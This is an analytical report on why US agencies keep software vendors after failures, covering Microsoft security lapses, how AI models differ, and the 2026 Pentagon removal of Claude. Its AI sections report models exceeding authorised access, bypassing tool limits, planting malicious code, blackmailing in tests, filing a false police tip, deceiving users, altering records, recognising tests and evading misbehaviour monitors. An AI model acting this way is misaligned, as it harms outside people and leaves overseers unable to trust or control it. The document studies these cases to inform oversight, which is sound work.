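On 18 July 2025 the security firm Eye Security noticed large-scale attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. The attackers used a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fully fixed. The flaw affected servers that customers ran themselves (Microsoft, *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities*, 2025). CISA warned that intruders could read everything on a server and run their own programs on it (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day*, 2025).

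The attackers also tried to steal the servers' machine keys, which SharePoint uses to check that data sent to it is genuine. An intruder with those keys could get back in even after the customer installed Microsoft's fix, so Eye Security told customers to also replace the keys and restart their servers.

The response was again to make repairs. Agencies had more control than during Storm-0558 because they owned the servers and could patch them or turn them off. An agency could avoid flaws of this kind by moving its documents to Microsoft's cloud, but would then depend on Microsoft even more.

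### Engineers in China on Defense Department systems

Three days before Eye Security noticed the SharePoint attacks, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who took instructions from the foreign engineers. An engineer described a job, such as changing a firewall, and the escort pasted the engineer's commands into the government's system.

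The escorts often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one told ProPublica. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the arrangement, said audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. ProPublica reported no case in which an engineer had used the access to spy. But Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data, and an engineer in China could hardly refuse a request from them.

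Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, had never heard of them and said he probably should have. The security plan that Microsoft gave the department in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China, according to a copy that ProPublica obtained. Of Microsoft's recent failures, this omission looks most like the conduct that False Claims Act cases address, though the government has not announced a suit over it.

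The government responded with restrictions. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department systems that July, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth condemned the practice. In August Hegseth announced an investigation, an outside audit and a "letter of concern" to the company about a "breach of trust". ProPublica explained that such a letter is milder than a cure notice, which can lead to termination of a contract if the vendor does not fix the problem.

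In September the Pentagon banned its technology vendors from using staff in China on its systems. A law signed in December barred people in Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as China, from accessing the department's cloud. The Pentagon did not answer when ProPublica asked that month how its investigation and audit were going. In March 2026 its inspector general began a separate audit required by the new law, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026).

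The law covers only the Defense Department, but Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, its standard government cloud. Civilian users of Microsoft's cloud included the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Microsoft suggested that it would stop using China-based engineers for them too.

An agency that wanted to leave Microsoft over this would have struggled to find out whether another vendor was safer. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record when ProPublica asked whether they used escorts, and Oracle did not respond. The Pentagon could have required all of them to answer before its next large purchase. In May 2026, nine months after the letter of concern, it announced the $9.7 billion agreement for Microsoft products.

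### Flaws that Mythos found faster than Microsoft could fix them

In 2026 Anthropic gave Microsoft and other software makers early access to its Mythos model so they could find flaws in their products before attackers did. About 50 Microsoft employees used it. In April it found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, according to internal documents and a recording of a May meeting that ProPublica reviewed. It found still more in the first half of May. A manager said at the meeting that Mythos was finding flaws faster than the company could patch them.

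The engineers were working to a deadline of 31 May, when they expected the rest of the world to have similar tools. One employee seemed to take comfort in thinking that attackers would not have Microsoft's source code to search. Colleagues quickly pointed out that hackers had obtained parts of it over the years.

Microsoft planned to fix the critical flaws first, then the important ones in August, then about 300 "moderate" ones. Most software companies set priorities this way. But Mythos can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so a flaw that looks safe to leave may not be. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, told ProPublica that Microsoft's approach might underestimate this risk. He now advises Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see its model, but researchers at the security company Rapid7 have since found two SharePoint flaws that together let an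 attacker take over a server without logging in. Microsoft had fixed both by August, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63520* (2026).

Microsoft released fixes for more than 200 flaws across its products in June and more than 600 in July, both records at the time. It would not tell ProPublica how many of the flaws discussed at the May meeting it had fixed. It said security was its top priority and that it had invested heavily in staff and AI tools to handle the volume.

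Repair was the right response here, and customers should want a vendor to find flaws before attackers do. The number of flaws is poor evidence that Microsoft's software is worse than anyone else's. The whole industry, including the volunteers who maintain open-source software, faces the same surge in discovered flaws, and no comparable figures for Microsoft's competitors are public. Still, Microsoft has a lot of old code, and former employees told ProPublica that the company treated fixing flaws as a cost and preferred to put its best engineers on new products. Agencies also have to install hundreds of fixes a month, so they can fall behind even when a vendor keeps up with its own flaws.

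### How far agencies chose to stay

None of these four problems led the government to withdraw a Microsoft product. In each case, leaving at once would have achieved little.

| Problem | Response | Likely effect of leaving at once |
|---|---|---|
| Russian breach, disclosed January 2024 | Repair | The hackers would still have had the email and passwords |
| SharePoint attacks, July 2025 | Repair | No new break-ins through SharePoint, but intruders could remain elsewhere on the network |
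| China-based engineers, July 2025 | Restriction | Data would have moved to a competitor that might use similar support staff |
| Flaws found by Mythos, 2026 | Repair | Agencies would have faced an unknown number of flaws in another product |

Staying was therefore reasonable in the weeks after each failure. It is harder to defend in the years that followed, when agencies had time to plan a move and contracts came up for renewal. A customer with a real choice would probably have used the failures to bargain for an independent check on Microsoft's repairs, or at least invited a competitor to bid. The Pentagon did bargain, but the result was a lower price for buying more from Microsoft. It signed the agreement about two months after its inspector general began the audit of access from China and other hostile countries.

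How much choice an agency had also depended on the product. It could replace a SharePoint server or a separate security tool within a normal budget, so keeping one was largely a choice. Few agencies could have moved their email and logins before the next renewal, because so much else relied on them. Agencies were mostly forced to keep those services, even if many officials were also satisfied with them.

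The failures had different causes, and the government dealt with each separately. An old test account, a flaw in a document server and a badly supervised support team can each seem fixable with one repair or new rule. The CSRB condemned Microsoft's security culture in 2024 because it had looked at the company's mistakes together. The Board had no members by the time of the SharePoint attacks and the discovery of the engineers in China.

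## How an AI model differs from other software an agency depends on

The reasons agencies kept SolarWinds, Microsoft and CrowdStrike could also lead them to keep a frontier AI model whose safety is in doubt. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Agencies adopt AI models at low prices and after little review, then build their work around them.
2. Agencies stayed with vendors after proven failures, so weaker evidence against an AI model will not make them leave.
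3. The developer will offer a repair, and agencies will accept it as a reason to stay.
4. Moving to a rival model will cost an agency more than it gains in safety.
5. Agencies will therefore keep using the model.

Buying an AI model is much like buying other software, but the comparison is weaker after a failure, because a faulty model is harder to repair than most software and may be easier to replace.

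### Low prices and thin reviews

In 2025 the Trump administration announced deals that let agencies use OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. ProPublica compared these deals with Microsoft's free year of G5. Every Defense Department customer that accepted the free year went on to pay for the upgrade.

The bill for an AI model could also rise in a way that G5's did not. Microsoft charges for G5 by the user, so an agency can work out the cost from its headcount. GSA warns that AI "usage costs can grow quickly" and advises agencies to set limits. Where a developer charges by use, each task an agency gives the model adds to the agency's bill, and the agency would also have to move that task if it left the developer.

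But only Microsoft made its offer, while several AI developers made theirs at about the same time. An agency could try ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for a total of $1.89. Staff who have used all three can drop one more easily than staff who know only Microsoft's tools can drop Microsoft. The low prices therefore encourage agencies to depend on AI, but not necessarily on one model.

Security review does little to protect an agency from choosing a bad AI model. FedRAMP, which reviews how cloud services protect data, has far fewer staff than in 2024. Even with enough staff, its review would cover only part of the risk, because a service could encrypt everything and patch promptly while its model ignored the limits that users set.

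Some AI tools also reach agencies through vendors they already use. In September 2026, Microsoft began offering selected agencies a preview of MDASH, a security tool in which groups of AI agents search programs for weaknesses and check whether an intruder could exploit them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*). An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. MDASH uses several models and runs in Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for agencies, according to Microsoft executive Phillips (2026) in *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government*.

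An agency that doubted one of the models in such a tool would probably need Microsoft to remove it. Microsoft could also replace the model without the agency having to rebuild anything. Buying AI this way may tie an agency more closely to its cloud vendor than to any AI developer.

Agencies already use AI widely. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, and more models were planned, Nextgov reported. The number of users doesn't measure how much work would stop if one model disappeared, and a platform with several models should make losing one less disruptive. Agencies are adopting AI much as they adopted earlier software, but it is less certain that they are coming to depend on a particular model.

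### What counts as evidence against a model

After Storm-0558, the State Department had a log of the intrusion and a count of about 60,000 stolen emails. Doubts about an AI model more often begin with a test result or a developer's report, sometimes before anyone has been harmed.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of misbehaviour by the company's Claude models. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

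In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank.

These incidents happened while Anthropic was testing Claude or using it internally. The agencies that owned the websites had no part in that work, so cancelling a Claude contract would not have kept Anthropic's agents off their sites. The White House responded by directing AI companies to secure their systems, which suited the problem better than telling agencies to stop using Claude.

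Most of what the public knows about the incidents comes from Anthropic. The company withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Outsiders cannot easily check its judgment that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". The White House statement also relied on Anthropic's assurance that the activity had stopped. Anthropic did volunteer embarrassing information, which is more believable than its reassurances.

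A developer can also miss incidents in its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of what a model wrote and did, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that the search had left out some transcripts. It found a fourth case among them.

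Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Automated checks selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases as serious as the first four. These records are much fuller than the logs Microsoft had in 2023, so an AI incident can leave at least as much evidence as a breach. But the developer holds the evidence and decides where to look, and in this search it relied on its own model to review the selected transcripts.

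Governments can test AI models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The result is more credible because AISI does not sell the model. But AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. An agency therefore could not use this rate to predict how often a model would misbehave in its own offices.

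On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision based entirely on tests. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorized and for telling them what work it had done. Geo News (2026), in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it would go beyond its instructions without checking with the user.

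This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch for safety, and it spared agencies from having to decide about the model. But OpenAI ran the tests and set the passing score, and it confirmed the decision only after the Journal reported it. If the model had narrowly passed, agencies might have received it without learning how close the result was.

The government's powers are also poorly suited to acting on this kind of evidence. CISA issues emergency directives for substantial threats, and attackers were already exploiting Orion when the agency issued one in 2020. A worrying test result that involves no attacker or victim would be much harder to present as an emergency.

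### Why a clean test result may mean little

A clean test result is also less reassuring to officials if the model can detect that it is being tested. A model with a harmful tendency might then behave well during the test and badly when the agency uses it.

The size of the effect depends on how often the test would expose a harmful model. Let h be the chance, before the test, that the model has a harmful tendency, and d the chance that the test exposes the tendency if it exists. If a safe model always passes, the chance that a model is harmful despite a clean result is

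h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of being harmful and that a test exposes a harmful model 90% of the time. A clean result then cuts the chance that the model is harmful to about 2%. But if a harmful model recognizes the test four times out of five and always behaves well when it does, the test exposes it only 18% of the time, and a clean result cuts the chance only to 17%. Repeating the test would add little if the model recognized it again for the same reason.

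A model can also do harm when it mistakes real life for a test. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A model might therefore behave worse in a test than at work because nothing in the test seems real.

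Anthropic tested this explanation by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 still attacked them, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm, so the false instructions explain only part of its behaviour. But Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack. It notes that the models kept to their assigned task, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done.

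Developers can check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs that it has recognized a test. But this check may be getting weaker. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's flagship model respects safety restrictions more reliably than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but also has more control over what appears in its reasoning. Under adversarial conditions, the model can sometimes evade misbehaviour monitors. Officials can therefore have less evidence that a newer model is safe, even when it is safer than the old one.

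An agency can rely less on artificial tests by recording what the model does in ordinary work and having staff check a sample. However, those records cannot show how the model would behave in a rare situation that has not yet come up, and such situations may be the dangerous ones.

### Repairing a model

Microsoft shut out Storm-0558 by revoking a key, and CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. Both companies could identify what they had to change. An AI model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside it, and developers usually cannot tell which of them to change to correct a harmful tendency. They can train the model further, filter what it does or restrict what it can access, but none of these is known to remove a harmful tendency reliably.

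Further training can still help a great deal. The Jerusalem Post reported that in 2025 tests set in a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios. Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company says it has fully removed the behaviour from newer models.

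*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic safety document, reports a similar improvement. In one test of recklessness, the failure rate fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. In a harsher test, in which the testers wrote the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview still acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

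The second test is a reason not to treat 0.8% as the model's failure rate at work. Low rates can also produce many incidents across a large government. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, but an agency that generates a million outputs could still see dozens of incidents.

Retraining an AI model to correct one fault may leave others. After reporting progress in reducing blackmail by AI models, Anthropic published case studies of other failures, in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program's code or mislabelled a transcript. Retraining can also improve a model in one way and leave it deficient in another, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. An agency that receives a retrained model therefore has to test it again, including for faults that the old version did not have.

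Some repairs change how the developer works more than they change the model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its security, monitoring and alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend). It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August 2026. It also introduced an evaluation that can stop its own staff from using a new model, according to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. SolarWinds made a comparable repair when it redesigned its build process, and its customers also had to take much of that on trust.

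A developer that cannot remove a fault can try to contain it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program the company built to watch for attempts to break out of a test environment, block the action, end the task and alert a person. After the October disclosures, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could be confident of controlling its agents. Sizov (2026), writing on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported that Anthropic also acknowledged its alignment training was not yet good enough for skills such as searching the web and using a computer.

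Agencies can contain a model too. CISA let agencies resume using Orion only if they cut its servers off from the public internet and monitored them closely. An agency could likewise deny a model web access, let it read records but not change them, and require an employee to approve each action. Agencies can impose these limits without the developer's help, unlike the fix for Microsoft's stolen key. But every limit makes the model less useful, and an agent that needs approval for each step may save little time.

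AI developers will probably offer repairs, as the argument from the software cases assumes. But agencies would have less reason to rely on those repairs than on CrowdStrike's, because CrowdStrike could show that it had found and fixed the bug. A closer comparison is Microsoft after Storm-0558, when the company had stopped the known attack but could not explain how the attackers had obtained the key.

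### Replacing a model

For simple uses, an AI model may be the easiest to replace of all the software an agency depends on. Rival chat assistants can answer the same plain-language question about the same document, so an employee who uses one to draft letters could switch to another in an afternoon. The switch would not require changing the agency's login system or stored email, and it would not leave any computer unprotected in the meantime.

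Automated work is harder to move. Imagine a benefits agency that uses a model to sort claims. Several parts of the system would have grown up around that model:

| Part of the system | What the agency must do for a new model |
|---|---|
| Prompts, the written instructions for each task | Reword them, because models respond differently to the same wording |
| Tools, the programs the model uses to look up records or send letters | Reconnect them and check that the new model uses them correctly |
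| Evaluations, such as old claims with known answers | Run them again, and add cases that catch the new model's mistakes |
| Staff habits | Teach reviewers which kinds of claim the new model gets wrong |

The new model might accept all the old inputs but make different mistakes, which staff would not yet know to look for. There is no good public estimate of what such a change costs a federal agency. Some of the old work would carry over, because a set of past claims with correct answers is useful for judging any model. An agency that maintains such a set can switch vendors more quickly and find out whether a rival model is better.

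A customer can usually keep running old software on its own machines for a while, but a developer that hosts an AI model can remove it within hours. In June 2026, a federal export-control order led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, though older Claude models stayed available, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Agencies sometimes have to be prepared to switch models the same day, which is a practical reason to keep a second one ready even if they have no doubts about the first.

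### Defects that rivals share

An agency gains from switching products only to the extent that the new one is less risky, so even a cheap switch to another AI model is wasted if that model has the same fault. In its 2024 report on Microsoft, the Cyber Safety Review Board identified specific protections that Google, Amazon and Oracle had and Microsoft lacked. The evidence on AI models gives an agency much less reason to expect a rival's model to be safer.

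In 2025 tests, researchers found that Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and saw similar patterns in other developers' models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in 2026, and both Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had escaped closed test environments. An OpenAI model also gained access to Australia's health system database.

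Models from different developers are likely to have some of the same faults, even if they share no code. Developers train on much of the same internet text, so if stories about evil AI led Claude to attempt blackmail, they could lead rival models to do the same. Developers also reward their models for completing tasks, which may encourage any of the models to work around an obstacle instead of stopping.

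Rival models may still differ in how often they misbehave. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap could reflect a real difference in safety, but it is impossible to compare the models' rates without knowing how many runs each had and on which tasks.

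Shared faults also weaken the case for spreading work across several developers. Two vendors that each have a 10% chance of failing will both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but up to 10% of the time if the same fault causes both. Using several models still protects an agency against one developer's outage or price rise, but it offers less protection against a tendency that all the models share.

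### What these differences predict

Taken one at a time, the differences between AI models and earlier software do not all point the same way.

| Difference from earlier software | Predicted effect on readiness to leave |
|---|---|
| Several developers offer nearly free access | More ready, because staff can try the alternatives |
| Some models come inside an existing vendor's tools | Less ready to drop the tool, though the vendor may change the model |
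| Evidence often comes from tests and developers' reports | Less ready, because officials can always wait for better proof |
| Developers have no reliable way to remove a harmful tendency | More ready, because a promised repair is worth less |
| Rival models take similar inputs | More ready for simple uses, and somewhat more ready for automated work |
| Rivals may share the defect | Less ready, because moving may not reduce the risk |

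The clearest conflict is that an agency has good reason to leave a model its developer cannot reliably fix, but a rival model may have the same defect, and its developer may be no better at fixing it. The safer choice may then be to stop using AI for the task, which could disrupt the agency's work far more than changing models. In August 2025 the federal chief information officer said that the administration hoped AI would make up for staff losses, Nextgov reported. If agencies let AI take over the work of employees who leave, they will have fewer people who can take it back. They could then find it very hard to stop using AI altogether, even if they could easily drop any one model.

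An agency also needs less evidence to drop a product that is easy to replace. Officials hesitated to remove Microsoft's email even on strong evidence, because the move would have been very disruptive. An agency that can change chat assistants in an afternoon can act on a suspicion and change back if the suspicion proves wrong.

An agency is probably most willing to drop a model when it uses the model for simple tasks, has another available, and learns from an independent tester that the other model has a much milder form of the fault. It is probably least willing when the model runs automated work inside an existing vendor's product and every rival seems to have the same problem. If models are easy to replace, officials could also drop one over price, politics or a contract dispute, so a case such as the Pentagon's removal of Claude is evidence of how agencies respond to safety failures only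 if safety was the reason.

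## What agencies did with Claude and Grok in 2025 and 2026

Agencies kept SolarWinds, Microsoft and CrowdStrike after serious failures, but the Pentagon withdrew Claude in about seven months, though Claude had no such failure. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. At the time, the Pentagon was running Claude on its classified networks. Officials objected to Anthropic's limits on military use of the model but had few complaints about how the model behaved.

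### The dispute over two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest public account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

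Throughout this time, Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military was using the model.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. It was more doubtful about Claude than the Pentagon was. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

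Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

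Anthropic refused on 26 February. Trump's order came the next day and gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using Claude six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the ban.

### What each side argues

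The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, and that no vendor should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the security case in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also claimed that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations. By his account, its leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation.

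Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular operations, and Amodei had told the Pentagon so before the designation. The company also said that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

During the lawsuit, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic might switch Claude off mid-operation and argued instead that the company could secretly tamper with a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its distrust of the company. Some distrust is reasonable because a customer cannot fully inspect a model and has to rely on the developer's honesty, but that is equally true of the models that replaced Claude. Michael also undercut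 his own memo when he emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws, as its appeal brief explained (Anthropic, 2026).

Lin heard the challenge to Trump's order and to the first designation, which rested on a 2010 defence procurement law. She blocked both on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public and had given it no chance to respond first. That law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and in her view open disagreement over contract terms was not such a risk. She also found no sign that officials had considered milder measures, as the law requires.

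The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the law behind the orders against Acronis. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the designation. According to the decision, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms prompted the designation.

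On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This is the closest the official case comes to a worry about Claude's behaviour, though the judges feared that the model would do too little, while doubts about a frontier model's safety are usually about it doing something harmful.

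On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again. Lin stressed that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes.

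### How long the removal took

| Date in 2026 | Step in the removal |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon |
| Early March | The Pentagon begins testing rival models |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days |
| 20 March | A Marine Corps official says the Corps will not use Claude in Maven |
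| 27 August | Trump's six months end |
| 1 September | The 180 days end |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% of the work has moved |
| 11 October | Palantir's technology chief says the Pentagon has replaced Claude |

The 5 March date is from Lin's order; Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion gives 6 March.

The hardest system to change was probably Maven, which Palantir built for the military. Claude was part of Maven, which analyses classified data and helps commanders find and rank targets. Pentagon leaders had already called Claude a security risk, but McNamee, citing the Washington Post, reported that the military would keep using it in the war with Iran until a replacement was ready.

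The search for a replacement began within days. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes tests in which 25 "power users" compared rival models. Colonel Arlon Smith, speaking for the Marine Corps, told Rozouvan and Barton that the Corps was following department guidance (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In July, the Taiwanese site TechNews reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September.

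The department as a whole missed its deadline. On 26 August the Russian business site BFM.ru reported that the Pentagon had removed 90% of Anthropic's products and expected to finish in late September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael gave the same figure two weeks later. He said that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September. If both figures are right, the department made little progress in those two weeks.

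On 11 October, seven and a half months after Trump's order, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Sankar and Michael both had reasons to describe the move as a success, since Palantir sells Maven and Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic. No independent check of the removal is public.

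The withdrawal also had gaps. Government lawyers told Lin's court that the first designation did not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. It is unclear whether the agency was still using Mythos in October or whether Michael accounted for that use in his 90% figure.

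### What the removal cost

The Pentagon has not published the cost of replacing Claude. According to Scientific American, it might be high because staff have to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and a replacement must pass strict security reviews before it can run on a classified network. One expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Users also have to learn the new model's weaknesses.

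According to Circlo, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that recertifying replacements for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months. If Michael and Sankar are right, the Pentagon finished much sooner. Circlo also reported that some staff had gone back to analysing data by hand in Excel and that losing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had frustrated developers. These reports are thinly sourced, but they describe the kind of disruption one would expect in the first months.

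Michael said the move had "been great". He added that Maven users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home produced as much as four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build AI agents, and did not say that its models were worse.

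Companies bore some of the cost, which would not appear in the Pentagon's own accounts. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer products they sold to the military. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own machines. Sankar said that people building applications in Maven choose which model to use. Michael called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", whoever made it.

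The case is strong evidence that switching costs don't have to stop an agency from replacing a frontier model. Claude was the main model on classified networks and part of a system in wartime use, but the Pentagon still replaced it within months because its leaders insisted. That same spring, the Pentagon signed its five-year agreement for Microsoft products.

The Pentagon's move is much weaker evidence that agencies would drop a model over safety. The government conceded that the move did not reduce the risk of a model misbehaving. The department accepted the burden of switching to be free of Anthropic's limits. An official worried about a model's behaviour would have to win the same support from top leaders, probably with less certain evidence and without a public quarrel to force a decision.

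### What civilian agencies did

Civilian agencies moved much faster than the Pentagon. Most of what is known about their response comes from internal messages the government had to produce in the California case.

| Agency | Action | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for agencies | 27 February |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | 27 February |
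| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorize a Claude model | 28 February |
| Treasury | Announced that it was ending all use; Claude was gone by the end of the week | 2 March |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Paused work that used Anthropic's models | Week of 2 March |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access "until further guidance" | 3 March |
| Homeland Security | Told staff to set up firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools | Early March |

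The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". HHS had therefore decided to remove the model before it knew which work depended on it.

That speed suggests most of these agencies used Claude for tasks they could easily interrupt or move. The removals may still have caused problems, but the messages contain little about what happened to the work.

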